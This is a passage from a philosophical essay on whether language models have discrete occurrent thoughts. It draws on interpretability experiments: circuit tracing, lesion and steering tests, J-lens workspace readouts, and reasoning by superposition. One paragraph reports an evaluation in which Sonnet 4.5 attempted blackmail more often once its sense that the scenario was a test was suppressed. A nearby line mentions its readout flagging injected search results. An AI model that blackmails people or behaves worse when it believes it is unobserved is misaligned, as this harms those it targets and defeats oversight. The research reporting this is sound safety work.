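Language models give a closer parallel to Clouseau. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" by an association learned in training. The researchers found evidence of both routes operating together.

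The researchers separated the routes with a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's feed-forward sublayers, with 30 million sparsely active features, and kept the model's own attention patterns. For the Dallas prompt, they drew a graph whose nodes are active features and whose links are the effects of one feature on another. They then grouped features with related meanings, such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph also has nodes that nobody can interpret, which stand for whatever the substitute does not reproduce.

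A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. The two contents needed for the answer, which state and what kind of answer, can therefore be disturbed separately.

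A prompt about Oakland, similar to the one about Dallas, activates features for California. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swaps that inserted something other than an American state sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

Like Clouseau, the model had two ways to reach the same conclusion. But both routes pushed towards "Austin", so the direct route, unlike the thought of the train, was not idle. The swap shows that the "Texas" route can override the direct one, but not how much each contributed to the original answer.

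The suppressions don't settle that either, because Lindsey and colleagues set the features to a negative multiple of their original value rather than to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through Texas adds 2 to the score for "Austin", the direct route adds 3, and the best rival answer scores 1. Removing "Texas" leaves "Austin" at 3, still above the rival. Setting "Texas" to minus twice its value changes its contribution to −4, so "Austin" drops to −1, below the rival. Someone who saw only this result might think the answer had depended on "Texas", when the direct route would have been enough.

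Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The way they intervene guarantees part of the agreement between a graph and an experiment, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

The study of rhyme has a similar gap. Before writing the second line of a couplet, the model had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active, and it ended the line with "rabbit". This appears to be a case of one active plan acting while another stays idle. One of the main tests suppressed both plans together and inserted "green", so it shows that plans affect how the line ends but not that "habit" was idle.

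*ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for describing such graphs automatically, reports the model's most likely outputs on a Dallas and Austin prompt after an intervention on one cluster of features at a time. Intervening on most clusters made almost no difference. For instance, the probability of "Austin" stayed at 100 per cent after the intervention on the cluster labelled "state capital names". That cluster may have been idle, or another may have compensated for it. Interventions on two other clusters cut the probability of "Austin" to 1.0 and 2.6 per cent, but the most likely output became a pair of asterisks in one case and the digit 0 in the other, not another city's name. An intervention that breaks an answer in this way gives little evidence of what the content was doing.

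### Two kinds of evidence in one network

An experiment in the October 2026 study by Saha and colleagues is closer still to Clouseau's case. They trained ten small recurrent networks on a task from neuroscience. In every trial, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal indicating which of the two should determine its answer. The trained networks were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

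Saha and colleagues looked for a double dissociation, a standard that neuroscientists apply to brain damage. Damage to one part must impair one function and spare another, and damage to a second part must do the reverse. They score it as

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the drops in accuracy on the function each removal targets, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the drops on the function it should leave intact. If the two removals lower accuracy by 0.40 and 0.35 on their target functions and by 0.04 and 0.05 on the other function, the score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

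For motion and colour, deleting units gave scores near zero, as did deleting subspaces after rotating the axes. With a more flexible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, two 15-dimensional subspaces scored about 0.28. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and on colour by less than 4 per cent, and removing the colour subspace did the reverse. Rotation preserves right angles, so its failure suggests that the two subspaces are not perpendicular. If so, two functions can have separate causal roles even though the subspaces that carry them overlap.

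The experiment does not quite establish that the motion evidence was active but idle whenever the network reported colour. Saha and colleagues chose each subspace because it was sufficient for answering the corresponding question. The motion subspace might fill up only after the network has selected motion as relevant. In that case it would be empty during a colour trial, and removing it would not impair the network's performance. To show idleness, one would need to find the motion evidence in that subspace during a colour trial, swap it for evidence of the opposite motion, and see that the answer stays the same.

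The same networks show that it is easy to mistake a content that can be read from the activations for one that affects the output. With an older method, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for about 77 per cent of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence, and another that did almost as well for colour. The two directions were nearly at right angles, as one would expect if the contents were separate. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network's answers hardly depended on the information in that form.

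Saha and colleagues' causal evidence comes entirely from small recurrent networks. For vision and language models, they measured which images or sentences each subspace groups together, such as sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning. This shows that the information can be separated, but not that the model could still use one kind if the other were removed.

Moreover, they separated computations, so the lesson for thoughts is indirect. The separation vanished when two tasks shared part of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing them across a delay. For such pairs, the best score under any linear map was 0.05, compared with 0.70 for unrelated tasks in the same kind of network. Clouseau's thoughts of the hotel and the train probably feed the same inference, that the butler's story requires something false, so a test for separate computations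 could fail on them even if the thoughts are separate. In Othello, one rule about trapped discs applies to every square, yet an experimenter can still edit the squares individually. Separate computations would be good evidence of separate causal roles, but their absence is not good evidence against separate roles.

### What an intervention disturbs

An intervention on one content is informative only if it leaves the others roughly unchanged, and interference makes this hard. Suppose a vector holds two contents whose directions, $v$ and $w$, overlap by $c$. Removing the component along $v$ also removes part of the second content, so its reading falls to $1 - c^2$ times its true strength. The loss is a negligible 1 per cent when the overlap is 0.1, but 25 per cent when it is 0.5.

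Steering can do much more damage because the researcher chooses its size. Adding $\alpha v$ shifts the reading of $w$ by $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the overlap between $v$ and $w$. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value. If the model's vector has about 10,000 entries and the directions are random, a typical overlap is 0.01. Every other feature's reading then shifts up or down by about a tenth of the bridge feature's maximum, though most of them should be at zero. Beckmann and Queloz report that the steered model, asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature has a powerful effect, but the model no longer answered the question, so the result reveals little about how the feature works alongside other contents at ordinary strength.

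Deleting a feature at its natural strength is a gentler test. In the experiment by Liu and Deng described earlier, deleting a feature linked to an output word changed that word's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Deleting a control feature of similar size, active on the same token, changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. If the scores of the other words stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters the word's odds by a factor of more than two, while a change of 0.13 alters them by about 14 per cent. So one active feature can act on a word while another in the same vector has little effect on it. These cases favour that result, because Liu and Deng used the prompt that activated each linked feature most strongly and chose controls with no clear link to any word.

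Liu and Deng also mention benchmarks in which it was difficult to steer models effectively with such features. Failure to steer a model does not show that its contents are inseparable, because later layers may undo the change. In one Othello position, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The change held only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the later layers may still be using information from before the edit, or that the network repairs itself. For the same reason, a content can look idle when removing it at a single layer changes nothing.

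### Effects through a direction the model ignores

The opposite error is to find an effect that the model does not normally produce. Suppose that the thought of the train lies along a direction $d$ that no later layer reads. Another direction, $e$, at right angles to it, drives the suspicion, but has the same value whether or not the train was running. A researcher who searches for the direction with the largest effect may settle on the diagonal between them, $v = (d + e)/\sqrt{2}$. If the two inputs differ by $\delta$ along $d$, a swap along $v$ gives

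$$h' = h + \frac{\delta}{2}\, d + \frac{\delta}{2}\, e$$

The suspicion changes because the swap has moved the vector along $e$. In the model's ordinary operation, the later layers do not use information about the train, and that information does not move $e$. The swap will nevertheless lead the researcher to think that $v$ carries the thought of the train and that this thought produces the suspicion. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this error, called the subspace patching illusion, in 2023. One warning sign is that swapping the whole plane of $d$ and $e$ has no effect, since $e$ has the same value on both inputs. If $v$ really carried the content, swapping more of the vector around it should not remove the effect.

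A network trained on Othello provides a milder case. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often represents the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it does the board. In those positions, its representation of the board cannot have produced the first correct list of moves. Late in the game a simpler rule may be enough, because nearly every empty square is a legal move. Editing the board representation still changed the final predictions, with 0.112 mistakes per position compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the task, or that its later layers use the board to refine an early guess. The edit shows that the board representation can determine the moves, but not that it did so in the original game.

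Researchers also face a problem when they test a whole account of how a network reasons. Suppose that, on one account, the network works out whether the hotel was open, works out whether the train ran, and combines the two. The researcher looks for a map from activation vectors to these two values, swaps one value, maps back, and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. If it always does, the account is called a causal abstraction of the network. But if the map can be any one-to-one function, the researcher can choose it so that each swapped combination maps back to a vector that happens to give the required output. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, such unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Passing the test is then no evidence about how the network works, and Clouseau's mind would fit both an account on which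 he considers the hotel first and one on which he considers the train first.

The remedy is to restrict the maps and check that they can fail. Saha and colleagues allowed only linear maps and limited how much they could distort the space. For each of the ten networks that judged motion and colour, they also tried 100 random maps with the same amount of distortion, and refitted the method after shuffling the correct answers. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, the random maps 0.0009, and the maps fitted to shuffled answers 0.010. A flexible map can therefore fail, so its success is informative.

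### How much separation is enough

None of these experiments finds perfect separation, but ordinary explanation doesn't require it. Suppose a later layer reads the thought of the hotel and also picks up a little of the thought of the train, so that the strength of Clouseau's suspicion is $f_H + c f_T$, where $c$ is the overlap. If both thoughts have strength 1 and the overlap is 0.1, the total is 1.1, and he suspects the butler whenever it exceeds 0.5. He still suspects the butler if we remove the thought of the train, which lowers the total to 1, but not if we remove the thought of the hotel, which lowers it to 0.1. The thought of the hotel caused the suspicion, although the thought of the train made it slightly stronger.

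The same leak can become serious when many thoughts are active in one vector. If six unrelated thoughts each leak 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 0.6, and Clouseau suspects the butler although none of his thoughts bears on the butler. So partial separation is enough when the combined leak from the other active thoughts is smaller than the margin by which the act depends on the thought in question. In the same network, a confident judgement could have one thought as its clear cause, while a borderline judgement had no clear cause among the thoughts.

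Leaks also differ in kind from the effects that Ramsey and colleagues have in mind, which beliefs have because of what they mean. If a thought about algebra pushes Clouseau towards suspicion only because its direction happens to overlap with another, the thought is a cause of his suspicion, but its content is irrelevant. A defender of discrete thoughts can treat such leaks as noise in the mechanism, much as a distracting sound can affect a decision without being a reason for it. That defence is plausible as long as the noise stays small.

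The Dallas case needs a different answer, because both routes lead from relevant content to the right answer and their contributions add up. The natural conclusion is that the model produced "Austin" by both routes, in some proportion. This is compatible with common sense, since Clouseau too may have drawn on both of his beliefs. The causal test requires that there be a fact about which content acted, and there is no such fact where a network has merged the two contents.

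For whole propositions, the best evidence comes from Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments. The altered fact about Alice determined the model's answer to a question about Alice but had almost no effect on its answer to a question about Bob, although it was active then too. However, the two facts lay in the vectors of different tokens. The representations of Othello squares do share a single vector, and each amounts to a simple proposition, such as that a certain square is empty, but that vector has more than enough dimensions to represent them all separately. No test of this kind has yet covered the harder case, in which two complete propositions share a vector that represents more features than it has dimensions, and only one of them leads to a conclusion.

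## Which active contents count as occurrent thoughts, and how many at once

Templeton and colleagues found that up to 300 features were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet. If every active content were an occurrent thought, the model would have hundreds of thoughts per word. Few people would accept that, since many features track things like punctuation or fragments of words. The brain of the woman at the bus stop also does things that nobody calls thinking, such as keeping her upright. Bartlett's proposal that occurrent states are the active ones doesn't specify which of them are thoughts.

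In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block offered a possible criterion, which he called access consciousness. A state is access conscious if it is available for free use in reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. The woman's judgement that it is raining can lead her to open an umbrella, warn a stranger or conclude that the football match is off. The signals that control her posture cannot do these things. Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state. Like Bartlett's proposal, his criterion leaves open whether a network experiences anything.

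### Contents a model is poised to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for contents of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put an accessible thought into words, so the researchers searched the residual stream for directions that make the model more likely to say a given word, either next or later.

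Suppose a researcher nudges the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. If the nudge is small, the change is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

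$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final-layer vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. Apart from a normalising step, the scores $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$ therefore show which words $h_\ell$ generally disposes the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this readout the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token.

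The averaging is essential because, in any one text, almost any content might make the model more likely to say "yes". Over many unrelated texts such effects tend to cancel, which leaves the directions that make a word more likely wherever they occur. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

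The readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model, they are words related to the model's task, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers the workspace, after a theory of the human mind discussed below.

The J-space is the set of vectors that are sums of a few J-lens directions with positive strengths, usually no more than 25. The limit is necessary because, as with sparse autoencoders, there are more directions than dimensions. An autoencoder's directions change with the random seed, but the model's vocabulary fixes the list of J-lens directions. This makes the readout more repeatable but not more natural, since the vocabulary contains "Dog", "DOG" and " dog" as separate tokens and may have none for "sheepdog".

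### Reportable contents and the rest

To test whether these contents have effects, Gurnee and colleagues swapped a vector's components along two J-lens directions and left the rest unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

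The part of a concept's vector that lies in the J-space is small but accounts for much of this effect. The researchers used another method to build vectors for many concepts, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. In one task, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

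The model also uses information that it does not have ready to report. When it continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must track the line's length, but no number words appear in the J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at twenty positions in the text, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. People writing by hand also start a new line near the margin without thinking about the line's length. By Block's criterion, the model has a thought about the length only when it needs the number for something other than breaking lines.

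With a Spanish passage, by contrast, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage, spot a sentence in another language, name the language or name an author who wrote in it. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model gave the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. So the same active content affected the model's output on some tasks but not others. Clouseau's case instead requires two contents that could both support one conclusion.

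In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected, while summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own output.

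### From words to thoughts

These contents are single words, but an occurrent thought is normally a whole proposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the three are bound together. Sometimes the context supplies the missing connection. In the prompt about webs, "spider" has the same effects as a judgement that the animal is a spider would, because it leads to the number of legs spiders have.

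Other readouts resemble judgements about the situation. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the readout included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", and the model ignored the results in its reply. The readout may have reflected a judgement that the results were fake, but the same words might appear if the model only suspected it. In a test scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

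Removing the directions may change the model's behaviour by stopping it from writing that it is being tested, since what it writes influences what it does next. Neel Nanda suggests this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. This is simpler than the apparent explanation, that the model loses a judgement that the situation is staged, though Nanda expects that some real effect would remain.

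The criterion may also be too narrow. Someone planning a walk may picture the route without having a word for it, and the picture can guide what they say and do. Gurnee and colleagues accept that accessible human thoughts include images, and suggest that models might favour words because producing words is the only way they act. If we count sentences when we introspect, as Bogdan's remarks suggested, we count words when we use the J-lens, and words are even further from thoughts than sentences are.

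### Twenty-five words or six items

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens directions are active at once by adding them to a reconstruction one at a time until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. The median in the workspace layers was about 25. Together these directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions did, or at most 0.4 per cent each on average.

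Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the figure as "a few dozen concepts at a time". The paper itself warns that the figure may not equal the number of concepts or ideas, because several directions can together represent one idea. For example, after the model read the single word "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", which would not be enough evidence to credit a person with five thoughts.

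To get a better count, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in the readout of any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any time, however long the list became. At any single layer, only one or two were present. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present once the model had read the first few, even though it had not yet reached the rest. The total can exceed 25 because it pools several layers. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. Counting those members as separate thoughts would be like saying that someone who thinks about animals is thinking of every animal they know.

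A change of topic quickly cleared most of the readout. After eight animals followed by a single colour, colour words filled most of it and most of the animals had gone. Unlike interference, this dependence is compatible with the presence test, because people's thoughts also displace one another, and one state can displace another and still be separate from it.

The phrase "at once" is also ambiguous for a transformer. The count of six covers all the workspace layers at one token, and some of those layers act on the results of others. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of its readout in successively later layers. These look like successive thoughts, but they all occur while the model processes a single token. The model can also attend to the vectors of earlier tokens, so it may still have access to a content that has left the current vector. It might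 therefore have one or two contents at one layer, about six at one token, and many more in the text it can look back to.

### One content at a time in people

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced the idea of a workspace. In his theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately, and a content becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on networks of neurons.

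In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache say the human workspace can attend to only one representation at a time. They cite evidence that people concentrating on a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and that when people have to deal with two things close together, awareness of one can lag by hundreds of milliseconds. On this theory, Clouseau never has the closed hotel and the cancelled train fully in mind together. He attends to them in turn and holds the other in working memory, which Dehaene and Naccache say most estimates limit to three or four items. The causal test would then need restating for people, with one thought in the workspace and the other in working memory.

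The commentators think that the figure of 25 for the J-space is probably too high, because the words are partly redundant and may describe several sides of one object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may be best understood as a single "state of mind" or context. The Anthropic team added the list experiments while the commentary was in progress, and after that the commentators wrote of a small number of coherent ideas.

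The swaps show that this state of mind has parts, unlike the single state William James described. Replacing "spider" with "ant" leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model then answers the same question about a different animal. The contents may be unified in that they all concern one topic, but each can be replaced separately. James's claim that no separate idea corresponds to each thing requires a stronger kind of unity.

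Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether contents enter the J-space all at once or gradually. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends either to trigger widespread, lasting brain activity or to fade. They call this transition ignition. The Anthropic team looked for something similar by replacing the name of a country in an ordinary sentence with a blend of two countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two as the proportions changed. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model could hold two concepts at once when told to, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept.

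### Counting with an imperfect list

In one of the invited commentaries, the AI consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some of the model's representations are accessible in a way that most are not, but they distinguish this from the claim that the accessible ones form a unified stream. In a stream, the current contents influence what enters next, and shared mechanisms carry all of them to the rest of the system. The accessible contents might instead be a mere set, with some accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and with little influence on each other.

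How many thoughts can occur at once depends on whether the active contents form one stream or only a set. If there is one stream, its contents compete for limited room, and it makes sense to ask how many it can hold. If there is only a set, several lines of thought could run side by side, and a capacity measured in one task would be a poor guide to capacity in another. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream, such as intermediate results that shape later ones, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They point out that Gurnee and colleagues used average performance to identify the attention heads that copy J-space contents, so each head might carry only some of the contents.

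They also doubt that the J-lens can measure capacity. The model's real workspace may contain concepts that no single token names, such as "sheepdog" or a dog as the one performing an action. The lens would miss these, which makes the count too low. Redundant tokens make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on its readout. Tests on several languages and on misspelt words succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because his team made errors or because the model is weaker.

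The questions with an unspoken intermediate also gave a less convincing result. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate changed the answer, but swapping the answer always worked better. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other, and then the test would not show that the model has a separate content about France. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model works out the country first. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and overall he finds the evidence for a space of intermediate contents overwhelming. He is less sure of the detailed claims about the structure of that space, including the estimates of its capacity, and allows that some may not hold for other models.

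*J-Space* (2026), a post on the Hugging Face community blog, describes a smaller check on Google's Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24. The older logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step directly to an intermediate vector, showed "spider" only after layer 26. The post reports only readouts, so it doesn't establish whether Gemma uses the content.

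### Several steps of a search in one vector

Models that reason in words must choose one token at each step and continue from it. Some researchers instead train models to feed a vector back in as the next input. Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning by Superposition* that such a vector can carry several candidate steps at once.

Their construction solves a puzzle about a network of one-way roads. The input lists the roads, a starting place and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached. The first layer of a two-layer transformer gathers, for each road, the directions that stand for the places at its two ends. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every road that starts at a place it already contains and adds the places those roads lead to. After $c$ steps the vector is

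$$h_c = \sum_{v \in V_c} \lambda_v u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ steps of the start, $u_v$ is the direction for place $v$, and $\lambda_v$ is a positive weight. At the end, the model picks the destination that the vector contains.

Suppose roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The vector contains B and C after one step, and D and E after two. A model that writes out a single path has to choose between B and C, and if it picks B when the destination is E, it must go back. Zhu and colleagues prove that their construction needs at most as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two places. For transformers of fixed depth that reason in words, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places.

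The construction gives each place a direction at right angles to the others, so the vector needs at least as many dimensions as there are places, and no interference arises. Despite the title, this is not superposition in the strict sense. The construction shows that one vector can carry several steps of a search, but not that it could do so with fewer dimensions than places.

Zhu and colleagues also trained small transformers on puzzles of this kind. The trained vectors combined several places on the edge of the search, although the training did not direct the model to explore several paths at once. This is good evidence that training can produce such combined vectors in a small network on a suitable task. A large language model that reasons in vectors might use them differently, and the J-lens may not show how. Nanda points out that heavy training of this kind could move a model's representations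 away from directions that correspond to words.

### Several thoughts, one disjunction or a spread of credence

In the puzzle about roads, B and C can both be reached, so the vector can be read as a list of true propositions, one for each place. B and C are competing answers only if the question is which of them lies on the route. Suppose that exactly one of them leads to the exit and that the vector is $0.8\,u_B + 0.2\,u_C$. The model could be entertaining two thoughts, that the exit is past B and that it is past C. It could be entertaining one thought, that the exit is past B or past C. Or it could be in one state of uncertainty that gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2.

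Deleting the term for B would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the two terms are separate suppositions, the search from C should continue as before, and the model should be no more confident that C is right. If the vector expresses a disjunction, deleting B leaves the stronger claim that the exit is past C, so the model should become more confident in C. If the vector expresses a credence divided between B and C, deleting B must also shift that credence to C.

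Changing the weights can help distinguish a disjunction from credences. The disjunction "B or C" doesn't specify which is more likely, so changing the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 should not affect how the model acts. If the weights are credences, the model should favor B four to one before the change and be indifferent after it, and new evidence against B should shift weight to C by about the amount that probability theory requires.

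These tests are easy to run badly. A language model's output probabilities always add up to 1, so if the model has to choose between B and C, deleting B will make C more likely whatever the vector means. It is better to ask about C alone, for example whether it is certain that the exit lies past C. Larger weights may also have nothing to do with confidence. In a sum like the one above, a place that two roads lead to could get a larger weight than a place with one road, even though both can certainly be reached.

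Some results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the answer varies by case. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the readout contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". This is more plausibly one rough estimate than six thoughts, and it would support that reading if a swap that raised the weight of 43 shifted the reported number only slightly. In the sentences with blended countries, the activation was a graded mixture in the early layers, but that mixture reflected the input and need not have been a credence. By the layers from which the model can report, the activation had mostly settled on one country, so only one candidate was left to count.
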